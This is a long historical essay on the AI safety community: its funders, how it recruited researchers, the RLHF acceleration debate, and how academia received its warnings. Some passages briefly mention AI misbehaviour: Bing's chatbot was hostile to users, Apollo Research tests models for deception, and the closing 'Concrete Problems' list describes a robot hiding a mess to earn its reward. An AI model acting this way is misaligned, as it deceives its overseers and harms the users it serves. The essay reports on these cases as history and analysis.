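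When Open Philanthropy, a charity worried about AI risk, granted OpenAI $30 million, it was comfortable with its share of OpenAI's funding. The grant was 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged, but they never gave most of that money. Ngo puts the donations OpenAI received at $133 million, and OpenAI (2024) gives a similar total. The grant was 22.6% of Ngo's figure. Musk, OpenAI's most famous founder, gave $38 million, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), so Open Philanthropy gave nearly four-fifths as much as he did.

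The grant was even more valuable because Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017. The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* reports that Altman later said OpenAI had been running "on a shoestring". In 2018 it raised just under half of the $100 million it wanted, and Moskovitz's foundation was one of the main donors that year. OpenAI might have survived without this money, since Reid Hoffman was also giving, but it would have had to hire more slowly. It did not depend on charity for long, because in 2019 it set up a business that could take investment, and Microsoft put in $1 billion.

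In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, the blogger Benjamin Hoffman (2017) reasoned that OpenAI hardly needed the money and must have wanted the approval of a leading safety funder. He was wrong about the money, as almost anyone who believed the pledges would have been, but he may well have been right about the approval. Ngo similarly argues that OpenAI's authority on alignment depended on the safety researchers who chose to join it. Hoffman also counted the grant as larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, which is plausible, since those to the Future of Life Institute, MIRI and Russell's centre came to about $7.2 million.

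The board seat is harder to assess. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, when his family's new company became a competitor. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined the same year. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. A safety-minded minority could join the board of a leading AI company and even win a vote, but it could not enforce the decision.

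### The FTX Future Fund

For most of 2022, the field seemed likely to have a second very large funder. Sam Bankman-Fried ran FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and owned most of a trading firm called Alameda Research. He was an effective altruist and had said for years that he meant to give his fortune away. Alameda had already given MIRI $132,226 and was one of OpenAI's main donors in 2018. In February 2022 he launched the FTX Future Fund, aiming to give away at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. By September it had promised about $160 million, for pandemic preparedness and other causes as well as AI safety.

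Nick Beckstead, who headed the new fund, had been the main investigator of Open Philanthropy's first two grants to MIRI, so the people judging grants were not entirely new. But the fund gave budgets to many people outside its staff to hand out as they thought best, which might in time have spread the decisions among more people.

In November 2022 FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money, and the exchange could not pay them because Alameda had been using their deposits. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November and warned that the fund would probably break many of its promises. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

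People who had planned their work around a promised grant had to look for money elsewhere, and some who had already been paid had to return the money. Effective Ventures, the charity behind several effective altruist organisations, agreed to return nearly $27 million to the bankruptcy estate. Open Philanthropy invited applications from groups that had lost their funding, but paused most new commitments in this area while it worked out what it could afford. The field again relied on one main donor, who now had more applicants to choose from.

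Bankman-Fried had put much more money into building AI than into making it safe. In 2022 his companies bought about $500 million of shares in Anthropic, roughly three times the total the Future Fund had promised to all its causes. FTX's bankruptcy estate later sold the shares for about $1.3 billion to help repay customers.

### How a few opinions come to define a field

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million to AI work since January 2024. The article appeared soon after the name change in late 2025, so this is roughly $100 million a year. Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its main funder, which gives it some reason to be gentle, though the article is quite critical.

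Funders can seldom judge technical research on their own, so they ask researchers they trust, whose opinions help decide who can afford to do this work full time. After a few years, the people with salaries are training newcomers, reviewing proposals and advising funders themselves. A rival approach can shrink because its supporters can't find jobs, even if nobody sets out to exclude it. Open Philanthropy knew its grants had this kind of influence. In 2016 it decided against a large grant to MIRI, partly because the grant might have looked like a stronger endorsement than it intended.

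The donors' influence probably matters most in the training of new researchers. A small circle of donors close to effective altruism pays for much of MATS, a programme that pairs beginners with experienced researchers, and for a similar course called ARENA. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years. Many of the newcomers want to work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network does by studying its internal parts. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, considers this enthusiasm misguided and blames the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. His own organisation has different priorities, and beginners might just find the subject interesting. But Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, two academics who study language models, joked in 2024 that students need advisers and funders need people to fund, which also suggests that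 money plays a part.

The donors also funded work inside universities. Open Philanthropy gave Russell's Berkeley centre $5.6 million in 2016, and Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records another $12 million. Together, the two grants exceed the total Open Philanthropy gave MIRI. Russell already had some money, including about $280,000 from the Pentagon's research agency and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. But he would not have announced a new centre without a large additional grant, and Open Philanthropy knew of nobody else likely to provide one. It hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would help make safety a normal part of AI research.

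Here the donor, Open Philanthropy, brought a university into the field. A professor with tenure and a five-year grant can disagree with his funder more safely than a small nonprofit that must ask for money again next year. But Open Philanthropy still had a good deal of influence over the subject. It chose Russell partly because he cared more about the risks it worried about than any other academic of his standing that it knew of.

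For a $2.7 million grant to MIRI in 2019, Open Philanthropy tried leaving the decision to a committee set up to judge effective altruist organisations. This gave a few more people a say, but the committee members came from the same movement as the funder.

### Money from AI companies' shares

Future donors may be even closer to the companies whose work they are trying to make safe. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. Fortune reported at the time that each of its seven co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their equity. No one knows how much of this will go to AI safety, but even a small part could exceed everything the field has received so far. When investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025, 1% of the company was worth $1.8 billion, almost nine times what Coefficient Giving had spent on AI in about two years.

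OpenAI's charity, the OpenAI Foundation, already holds wealth of this kind. It owns 26% of the business, and most of its roughly $130 billion is in those shares, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Its first grants, totalling $40.5 million, went to nonprofits working on civic engagement and job training. Don Howard, who runs a Californian foundation, called this an "embarrassingly small amount of money" for an organisation with OpenAI's resources. Other charities doubt that the foundation can be independent of the company its wealth comes from.

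Some of the field's existing donors have had a similar conflict for years. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part in it. Both were giving to AI safety long before Anthropic existed, and neither needs the company to succeed because they have other fortunes. Anthropic's co-founders have most of their wealth in the company, so the size of their gifts will depend on how well it sells AI.

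This would matter most for organisations that judge the companies. METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced models for dangerous abilities, already employs several former staff of the leading laboratories. If a group like it depended on donations from Anthropic's founders, a damning report on the company could lower the value of its next grant. Groups that want to halt AI development would be in an even more awkward position, because their success would destroy much of their donors' wealth.

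An endowment would remove some of this pressure, as long as the charity sold its shares quickly and someone other than the founders chose the grants. It would not weaken the founders' control of the company because, according to Fortune, they can give away their equity and keep their majority of the votes on most questions.

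## Rationalist forums as a recruiting ground, and where the recruits went

The donors needed people to fund, and the community found many through its websites. At first it mostly waited for people to come to it. Yudkowsky published essays and a novel, which led a few readers to change careers. Some later joined AI companies to make the technology safer, and people in the field still argue about whether they also sped up its development.

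### From blog posts to training programmes

Overcoming Bias and LessWrong selected for patient readers. The Sequences run to hundreds of thousands of words, and anyone who finished them had free time, a taste for abstract argument and little fear of disagreeing with experts. Readers did not need a degree, a job in technology or any earlier interest in AI. *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which Yudkowsky published in instalments from 2010 to 2015, reached people who would never have read an essay on probability. In this version, Harry's adoptive father is a scientist, and Harry investigates magic by experiment. The novel hardly mentions AI, so it drew people who liked its way of thinking, and the forum introduced them to the risk from AI.

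MIRI's workshops selected for mathematical ability, partly because Muehlhauser hoped to draw very clever people into questions of strategy too. At the October 2013 meeting whose transcript Open Philanthropy published, he said he was getting some participants to read a draft of *Superintelligence* with him. MIRI left most of the work of growing the community to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which taught reasoning techniques. The two organisations later ran joint programmes, including one for computer scientists.

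Effective altruist groups, which spread through universities in the 2010s, attracted people who wanted to do good and had not yet settled on a career. The charity 80,000 Hours advised them on which jobs would do the most good, and it ranked AI safety highly.

MATS came last and selects for people who can produce research quickly. Fellows work with a mentor for 12 weeks and get $15,000, housing, meals and $12,000 worth of computing. Until the summer of 2026, each research stream reviewed its own applications, so it helped to share a mentor's interests. Applicants can rely on other people's judgment that the problem is real and their ideas about what to do, whereas a LessWrong reader in 2009 had to work out both alone. This makes the field easier to enter, perhaps even without thinking very hard about the problem.

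### How recruits say they arrived

The most detailed evidence about these routes comes from a survey that Open Philanthropy ran from September to November 2020. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* explains that the funder mostly invited people whom its staff or advisers knew and expected to have unusually valuable careers. Most of the 217 respondents were working, or interested in working, on the long-term future, though not all of them on AI.

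The survey asked respondents how much each of 34 organisations, writings and groups had helped them. They gave organisations 60–70% of the credit, writings 20–30%, and meetup groups and discussion sites 10–20%. On many of the survey's measures, the most helpful items included the writings of Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the philosopher Peter Singer, as well as 80,000 Hours and the Oxford institute. LessWrong, CFAR and OpenAI were in a second tier that did well on some measures and worse on others. So Yudkowsky's essays seem to have mattered more than the forum that grew up around them.

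Universities were also important, mainly for their students, whom the community was recruiting long before it had won over the professors who taught machine learning. Respondents gave the effective altruist groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard 40–55% of all the credit they gave to such groups. About 61% of respondents had studied at one of 15 leading universities, and 39% had a doctorate or were working towards one. But only a few had first met these ideas in a class, and nearly all of those classes were in philosophy, with just one in computer science.

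Rose acknowledges the survey's limits. It covers success stories, respondents knew that a major funder was asking, and most of the influences it recorded date from about 2015 to 2018, so it largely misses the years when LessWrong was new. Respondents reported bad feelings and bad effects more often for rationalist organisations and writings than for others. The funder's sample would have excluded anyone whom the rationalists had put off completely, so the actual harm was probably greater than the survey recorded.

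Surveys of effective altruists reach more people, but many of those people have nothing to do with AI. In an early survey, LessWrong was among the three most common places where respondents had first heard of the movement, though the organisers had advertised the survey there, which probably inflated its share. Rethink Priorities' *EAS2019 How EAs Get Involved* gives LessWrong 9.6% of 2,137 answers, level with 80,000 Hours and behind personal contact at 14%. In the *EA Survey 2022*, LessWrong was a less common starting point and personal contact had risen to 22.6%. These figures could understate the forum's influence, because a friend who passes on an idea may have found it on LessWrong.

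The forum's readers are hard to count. More than 3,000 people answered a LessWrong survey in 2016, but *2020 LessWrong Demographics Survey Results* (Jacobs, 2020) reports only 61 replies to an unofficial one, too few to describe the readership. Together, the surveys suggest that the forums mattered most early on, and that friends, student groups and career advisers later did most of the recruiting. They don't show how many good researchers the community would have gained by approaching computer science departments instead.

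### What became of the trainees

MATS's own advertisement, *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, counted 446 fellows over four years and reported that about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security and around 10% have co-founded start-ups in the field. Other counts are similar. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) found that 78% of 72 alumni were doing alignment research or related work, but only 46% of the alumni of the first four programmes had responded, and people who have left a field seldom answer surveys about it. The 2025 survey in *Where do MATS alumni go?* has 123 respondents and the same bias towards successful alumni.

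*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* partly avoids this problem by looking up the profiles of more than 600 people from nine fellowships instead of waiting for them to reply. The preliminary result was again about 80%. More than 10% had gone from one fellowship to another, which may mean that there were more trainees than jobs. In reply to a reader, the author estimated that about 30 people, or 4.5%, now worked at the leading AI companies outside the safety teams. Anyone on a safety team counted as working on safety, whatever the effect of their work.

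The effect of the training is harder to judge. In the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, one survey respondent wrote that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, would not exist without the programme. Another, from the research group Timaeus, thought that similar research would probably have happened anyway, but more than a year later. These are the alumni's own guesses, and people tend to give too much credit to a programme that started their careers.

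### Christiano, Amodei and Olah

The careers of famous readers, such as those who went on to run a laboratory, are a poor guide to how well the recruiting worked, because nobody keeps a list of the people who read the same essays and did not act on them. The famous careers do show how varied the routes were.

Paul Christiano took the clearest route from forum to laboratory. He was active on LessWrong from 2010. A MIRI workshop in November 2012 led to his work on how a logical system could assign probabilities to its own statements, which he soon presented at Harvard. After a doctorate in learning theory, he joined OpenAI in 2017 and eventually ran its language model alignment team. By the time Filan (2021) interviewed him, he had left for the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit he founded. The testing group that began there became METR. He later went to work on AI safety for the US government.

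Dario Amodei first appears in the record as a critic of MIRI. Holden Karnofsky opened the 2013 meeting by telling MIRI that he, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt often talked about how bad its strategy was. When Amodei raised his example of a vision system, Yudkowsky replied that he would be fairly happy to put one into a Friendly AI, provided it only described the world and did not choose actions. Yudkowsky was more afraid of a system that could rewrite itself, because one mistake might change its aims permanently. He also doubted that statistical testing could give even 90% confidence in a superintelligent machine.

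Steinhardt was less worried. He pointed out that almost no decision in the human brain depends on a single part, and he thought a machine without such robustness would not work very well. Earlier in the meeting, Muehlhauser had conceded that the quickest way to AGI was probably a tangle of machine learning and narrower programs, designed very differently from what MIRI would choose. Amodei went on to work on machine learning at several companies, including OpenAI, before he co-founded Anthropic. He seems to have come to AI risk through friends such as Karnofsky, and MIRI gave him ideas to argue against.

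Chris Olah, one of the Thiel Fellows at the 2012 Summit, had a different patron in Thiel, who might well have helped him without any forum. Olah worked at Google and OpenAI before Anthropic, and led much of the early research into what happens inside neural networks. Of the three, only Christiano clearly came from the forums, while the other two came through the donors and their friends.

### Those who left, and where everyone went

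Some recruits joined the companies and then turned against them. Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI, left in 2024 and began warning the public that the company was not ready for what it was building. Richard Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018, left in 2020 to do research at Cambridge, and then went to OpenAI. He admits that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of the attraction. He claims little credit for leaving OpenAI, since he left mainly because it had dissolved the team he worked with.

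Jan Kulveit, who works with a research group in Prague, sees a problem in admiring people like Kokotajlo, whom reporters listened to because he had worked at OpenAI. Someone with the foresight to refuse the job would have struggled to get noticed. Kulveit adds that in early 2023 his own group realized that language models needed somewhere to write out their thinking, as people do on paper. The group kept quiet about this and other ways to make the models more capable, and for the next few years it struggled to keep staff and raise money. People who decline to speed up AI leave little public record of it, so any list of careers will make the community look more eager to build AI than it was.

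| Destination | Examples |
|---|---|
| AI companies | Legg, at DeepMind; Amodei and Olah, at OpenAI and then Anthropic |
| Nonprofits and small research groups | Christiano, at the Alignment Research Center; MATS alumni, at Apollo Research and Timaeus |
| Government | Christiano, in the United States; Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, in Britain |
| Universities | Steinhardt, at Berkeley; Ngo, for a time at Cambridge |
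| Investment | Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, at his fund Situational Awareness |

Nobody has published a full count of how many recruits went to each destination. The group that went into investment is probably the smallest, but it has a great deal of money. By Ngo's account, Aschenbrenner's fund recently put $400 million into relieving a shortage in chip production, which will presumably help AI companies grow faster. Irving has described a milder version of the same tension. He thinks safety work inside companies can be worth doing even though it speeds up AI, but he found the arguments for it "uneasy to live in day to day".

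### Training from human feedback

Much of the dispute about these careers concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. This makes it good at continuing a passage but unreliable at doing what somebody asks. In RLHF, people compare the model's answers and mark which they prefer. A second model learns from these comparisons to predict people's preferences. The first model then writes more answers, the second scores them, and training adjusts the first to raise its scores. A simpler method, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate good answers that people have written.

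Christiano began writing about this approach in 2015. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) recalls that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought human judgements were too expensive to train on. He wanted to show that they were not, then turn to the harder problem of how people can supervise a machine whose work they can no longer judge. One idea was to have AI systems help the human judges. Another, proposed by Irving, was to have two AI systems debate in front of them.

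At OpenAI he considered starting with simulated feedback, but Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him to use real people. An early attempt with language models in 2017 was disappointing. Irving's team got the method working on language models in 2019, and Christiano's team improved it until it seemed good enough for products. Other OpenAI staff used it to make InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that follows instructions.

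### Ngo's case against the recruits

Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, argues that people who had joined the companies to make AI safe did much of the work that made it powerful. Amodei pushed OpenAI to build the larger models GPT-2 and GPT-3, partly arguing that safety research needed a model capable of discussing human values. He led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 specialised chips and released a paper showing how predictably models improve with size. The paper alerted academic researchers to the possibility of AGI. Irving supported making the models larger, while Christiano, as far as Ngo knows, opposed it.

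Irving then moved to DeepMind, where Hassabis doubted that a machine could learn much from language alone. Irving argued that language already contains a great deal of what people know about the world. In 2020 he helped start Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and he later led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback. Anthropic's first paper described a general-purpose assistant that its researchers had built to have something to align. Ngo does give the company credit for not releasing its chatbot, Claude, before ChatGPT came out.

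WebGPT is his most telling example. By 2021 John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, was teaching a language model to look things up on the internet. Ngo, who had just joined the company, remembers Schulman presenting this as alignment work, on the grounds that a model that could check its facts would be more honest. Several researchers who cared about safety joined the project. WebGPT already answered questions in conversation and learned from human feedback. A member of the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", and ChatGPT seems to have inherited much of WebGPT's code.

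Ngo worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, so some of this is first-hand, but he often relies on what colleagues told him. He also withdrew a claim that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back the paper on model size, after readers sent him evidence against it. The sequence of projects he describes is still convincing, but his claim that people found clever reasons for what they already wanted to do is harder to check.

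### Christiano's defence

Christiano had answered most of this three years earlier. He thought that imitation worked nearly as well as human feedback, and that other people would soon have used human feedback anyway. His "wild" guess was that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by a few days (0.3% of four years is about four days). He weighed those few days against the benefit of solving the simple version of a problem before attempting the hard one.

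Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, responded with astonishment in the comments on Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. ChatGPT had come out two months earlier and was on its way to becoming the fastest-growing consumer application in history. Habryka argued that human feedback was almost the only important difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and he thought that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as an extra $10 billion of investment. Christiano attributed its success to its training as a conversational assistant, to a release that let far more people try it, and to people not having noticed how good language models had become.

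Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it seemed. Habryka put yearly investment in AI at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of only 2–5%. Christiano accepted that, and guessed that the $10 billion might bring AGI forward by a week or two. He thought AGI might have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Habryka replied that the $10 billion would go more directly into AGI than most investment does, and would perhaps do three to five times as much to speed it up.

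*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) objects that small early advances grow into large ones. A commenter who had worked on alignment at DeepMind answered with an equation. Suppose that AI's capability, C, grows in proportion to itself, so that dC/dt = kC. A sudden jump from C to (1 + a)C then brings every later level forward by ln(1 + a)/k. This is the time the field would have needed to make the same advance without help, so compounding adds nothing to the estimate. The mathematics is correct, but it treats k as fixed. ChatGPT attracted investors and led rival companies to hurry, which would raise k, and the gain from a higher growth rate increases with time.

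Christiano also argued that holding back AI progress would only lead to a sudden jump later, because people would underestimate AI for longer and then rush to exploit it. Ngo replies that safety researchers have used this argument to justify speeding up almost everything, including algorithms, spending and public awareness, leaving nothing to slow progress down later. Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic and defends much of Christiano's work, agrees with Ngo that these arguments look bad in retrospect.

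### How much did human feedback matter to ChatGPT?

Ngo's main evidence that imitation was not good enough comes from OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT. Raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, to those from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Ngo adds that the larger model had already been through supervised fine-tuning. If so, the raters thought human feedback improved the answers more than a hundredfold increase in size did. But that detail is Ngo's own, and in the sentence he quotes, OpenAI calls the larger model simply GPT-3. If OpenAI meant the ordinary version, the comparison measures the combined effect of fine-tuning and human feedback, and cannot show that imitation alone would have failed. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, also warned that the small model had probably learned its raters' particular tastes.

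Christiano preferred to compare two later versions of GPT-3, one with the full method and one without, and found the difference real but modest. This comparison was also flawed, because the version without the full method had learned to imitate answers that people had rated highly and so had benefited from a cruder form of human feedback. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was hostile to some of its users in February 2023 and which he believed, based on an outsider's guess, had received only supervised training.

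Hassabis is a better witness because he had no stake in their argument. He had expected RLHF to fail on Sparrow because it seemed too easy, but afterwards he concluded, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." He may be overstating it, but human feedback probably mattered more to ChatGPT than Christiano said.

The claim that others would have done the work anyway depends on who the others were. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano named Schulman as one of them, a reinforcement learning specialist whose team built ChatGPT. Habryka answered that Schulman was himself concerned about safety and might have chosen other work if somebody had argued forcefully that RLHF work would speed up AI. The other companies with similar chatbots in 2022 were Anthropic, where many of the same people had gone, and DeepMind, where Irving had led the project.

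So Christiano may be right that he personally changed the date very little, because several colleagues with the same worries were ready to take his place. That defends his decision to join OpenAI better than it defends the community that supplied both him and the colleagues. If all of them had stayed away, the transformer and the first GPT model would still have existed, since researchers with no connection to alignment developed both. Somebody would very likely have taught such models to follow instructions, because the commercial reward was obvious, but it could have taken a year or more. Christiano's estimate of a few days covers only his own absence, not the absence of the whole group.

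## How academic machine learning received the warnings

Few machine-learning researchers acted on the community's warnings. In 2011, soon after the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) announced a plan to find recruits through professors, a LessWrong reader told it that "essentially no academics" believed it was doing high-quality research. The reader thought this reputation would hinder the plan and suspected that the institute had earned it.

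Carl Shulman, then on the institute's staff, answered that some academics valued its work. David Chalmers had called its decision theory a major advance, and a philosopher at Purdue University had in his dissertation named *Creating Friendly AI* as an inspiration, alongside books by John Stuart Mill and John Rawls. But Shulman admitted that these academics were a minority and that nobody on the staff had a doctorate. Most of the people he named were philosophers, who had little influence on what computer scientists took seriously.

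### Karnofsky's search for endorsements

Holden Karnofsky, who later ran the field's largest funder, was fairly sympathetic at first. In a GiveWell post (2010), he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject. He felt unqualified to judge the institute's arguments, so he looked for experts who accepted them.

Karnofsky asked the institute's staff about this in February 2011. According to GiveWell's notes, they said their two biggest endorsements probably came from Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal and had not found one. Karnofsky also wanted to see achievements that were hard to dismiss. The institute had few publications, and those were in philosophy. He suggested that it develop something harmless and useful, such as a program for speech recognition or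 translation, which would have been one of the likeliest ways to impress AI researchers. The staff disagreed because they feared that knowledge of general use in building AGI could help somebody build an unsafe one.

Karnofsky then spoke to Tallinn. In the GiveWell (2011) transcript, Tallinn quotes Moshe Looks, who led work on AGI at Google. Looks had told a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky, even though it was annoying to admit that he was right. Few people in Looks's position said such things, but his praise did not persuade Karnofsky.

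In May 2012, Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors. The post became the most-upvoted article in LessWrong's history (Alignment Forum, *Holden Karnofsky*), so the institute's supporters were at least willing to hear criticism.

Much of the post attacks the plan for Friendly AI. Karnofsky imagined that the institute had designed a Friendly AI with an apparently airtight argument for its safety, and had persuaded 100 of the world's ablest people to check that argument. He still put the chance of catastrophe above 90%, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. He thought it safer to build a tool like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the user the best one. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result. Nearly all software can run as a tool,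 and he found no clear explanation of why AGI would be different. He also thought that ordinary AI tools might change the world so much before AGI arrived that any theory of Friendly AI written in 2012 would be useless.

Karnofsky was just as worried about the institute itself. He reasoned that if it argued such momentous claims well, it should have more impressive endorsements. Supporters had pointed him to Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, but he had watched both speak at Singularity Summits and had the impression that they disagreed with the institute about the danger. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general. The institute had spent years cultivating well-known technologists, but Karnofsky did not count them as endorsing its central claim. He also complained that its supporters often blamed rejection on other people's inferior reasoning instead of improving their own arguments.

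In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser (2012) agreed that the institute's arguments were often vague, said that it "hasn't tried very hard" to get endorsements, and admitted that it had picked up some bad reputation. He saw the Oxford institute as the one that could bring academic credibility, while his own could do stranger things. He thought Yudkowsky's essays and novel had probably raised more awareness than precise academic papers would have. He answered the suggestion of building tools rather than agents by saying that agents are more powerful, so even if the first six teams were careful enough to build tools, the seventh might build an agent. His best evidence of academic respect was Russell and Norvig's textbook, which gave three and a half pages to AI risk and Friendly AI and left out the older and much larger academic field of machine ethics.

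Karnofsky later decided that he had misread the experts' silence. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he recalls assuming that they had strong counterarguments but were not bothering to state them. His best guess was that they had in mind the distinction between tools and agents. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he got to know people who worked in AI and learned that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject, or afraid of seeming unserious for discussing it, and did not necessarily have concrete objections. After *Superintelligence* came out, he heard that many of its points were new to them. He never saw a machine-learning researcher use his argument about tools, and he came to think agents might be easier to build than tools.

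By September of that year, Karnofsky (2016) had concluded in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that no academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on AI risk. Academic indifference had therefore lost the community money as well as respect, because a future funder had spent years treating it as evidence against the argument.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng made the best-known dismissal of the warnings. He had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before moving to the Chinese search company Baidu. *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a LessWrong post from early 2015, quotes him as saying that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said people might one day be dying of pollution there, but it was "just not productive" to work on that yet. He repeated the comparison for years. *The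 Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports a version about killer robots, from a talk in which Ng was more worried about jobs.

Splinter's *The case against killer robots* presents Ng's remarks as an answer to Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, neither of whom worked in AI. The community's success with famous people therefore also made its warning easier to dismiss, because an AI researcher who heard it from Musk could attribute it to ignorance of how the technology worked, without ever reading Bostrom.

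Still, Ng's argument was about timing and didn't depend on whom he was answering. He guessed that evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away. That guess has held up poorly, since eight years later the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement on extinction risk. His point about productivity was better, because in 2015 a machine-learning researcher who accepted the whole argument for AI risk would have struggled to find an experiment to run.

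In December 2015 the field's main conference held a symposium on the effects of machine learning on society. According to the Future of Life Institute, whose members helped organise it, the speakers included Ng, Yann LeCun of Facebook and Shane Legg of DeepMind, and Ng repeated his joke about overpopulation, this time setting it on Alpha Centauri.

### What a different strategy could have changed

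Several things kept machine-learning researchers away, and the community was responsible for only some of them.

The Singularity Institute had few peer-reviewed papers, partly by choice. Yudkowsky had spent several years writing essays and a book, and Shulman said Yudkowsky was also reluctant to release work he thought relevant to building AGI. Muehlhauser argued in the institute's defence that a research team needs a few million dollars a year and enough gifted people who care, and that the institute had to build a movement to get either. That is reasonable, but its peer-reviewed output rose sharply in 2012, once it made an effort, so it could have started sooner. It is less certain that computer scientists would have read the papers, since philosophers had written most of the existing literature and the problem did not yet have a technical form.

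The weak arguments were easier to fix, and Bostrom more or less fixed them. When Karnofsky skimmed *Superintelligence* before its release, he thought its message was very similar to MIRI's but more clearly and carefully stated. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it, and was greatly surprised when they did not. The book's reception is the closest thing to a test of how much presentation mattered, but other factors may have helped it: Bostrom had Oxford's prestige, Musk was recommending the book, and deep learning had made powerful AI easier to imagine.

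The community chose its association with the Singularity and could have dropped it at any time. The institute sold the Singularity Summit in December 2012 and renamed itself MIRI the following year. But Muehlhauser noted that AI risk resembles science fiction and apocalyptic religion anyway, and that resemblance remained after the name changed. The language-model researcher Naomi Saphra told Transformer that academics used to be as wary of the field as people are of a stranger trying to convert them.

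Researchers' reluctance to discuss AGI was the largest obstacle, and it was older than the institute. Stuart Russell ran a workshop called "The Big Picture" in the late 1990s and came away with the impression that most people in his field did not want to think about the long-term effects of success. GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) lists his explanations. AI researchers had invested their careers in the benefits of AI, so some took any warning as a technophobic attack. Thinking about distant risks also took time away from their projects. Many associated the subject with science fiction and with a fringe of the AI community that usually lacked strong technical credentials.

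The remark about credentials fits the Singularity Institute well enough. Better-qualified messengers would have helped, but they would not have changed the incentives. Russell thought the case for waiting had been stronger five or ten years earlier, before AI began to improve so quickly. An early campaign aimed at universities would probably have persuaded a few more people like him but left most of the field unconvinced until about 2014.

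### The academic route

Academics did examine the question without the institute. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main professional society for AI researchers, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. It met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. According to Russell, the panel mainly concluded that such technology was too far off to be a present concern. Respected researchers had considered the question carefully, so the AI risk community could not fairly say that nobody in the field had looked at it. Six years later Horvitz was on the committee that organised the Puerto Rico conference.

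The institutes at Oxford and Cambridge were better placed to persuade academics than anyone in Berkeley's rationalist circles. Muehlhauser quotes Bostrom as saying that it is much easier to interest academics and recruit recent PhDs from inside a university. But Muehlhauser described the Oxford institute as a highly productive philosophy department, and its standing did not automatically carry over to computer science. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge wanted to turn abstract speculation into technical research. In early 2014 Russell, who was on its advisory board, said these efforts were still at an early stage.

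As a next step, he wanted about a dozen researchers to go on a retreat for a week or two and work out a technical framework. After a few years of publishing, they might have useful results and could then ask the National Science Foundation or the Pentagon's research agency to fund a full programme. He thought public money was unlikely before that. Private donors moved faster, and Tallinn paid for the Puerto Rico conference within a year. Musk's $10 million followed.

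Something like Russell's framework appeared in June 2016. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano and two colleagues published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which hardly mentions superintelligence. They wrote that nobody needed extreme scenarios to discuss accidents productively. Their running example was a cleaning robot, and they described five ways it could go wrong:

- It might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to finish the job.
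- If its makers reward it for seeing no mess, it might cover the mess up.
- People might not have time to check its work often enough to teach it well.
- While trying out new methods, it might put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Habits it learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor.

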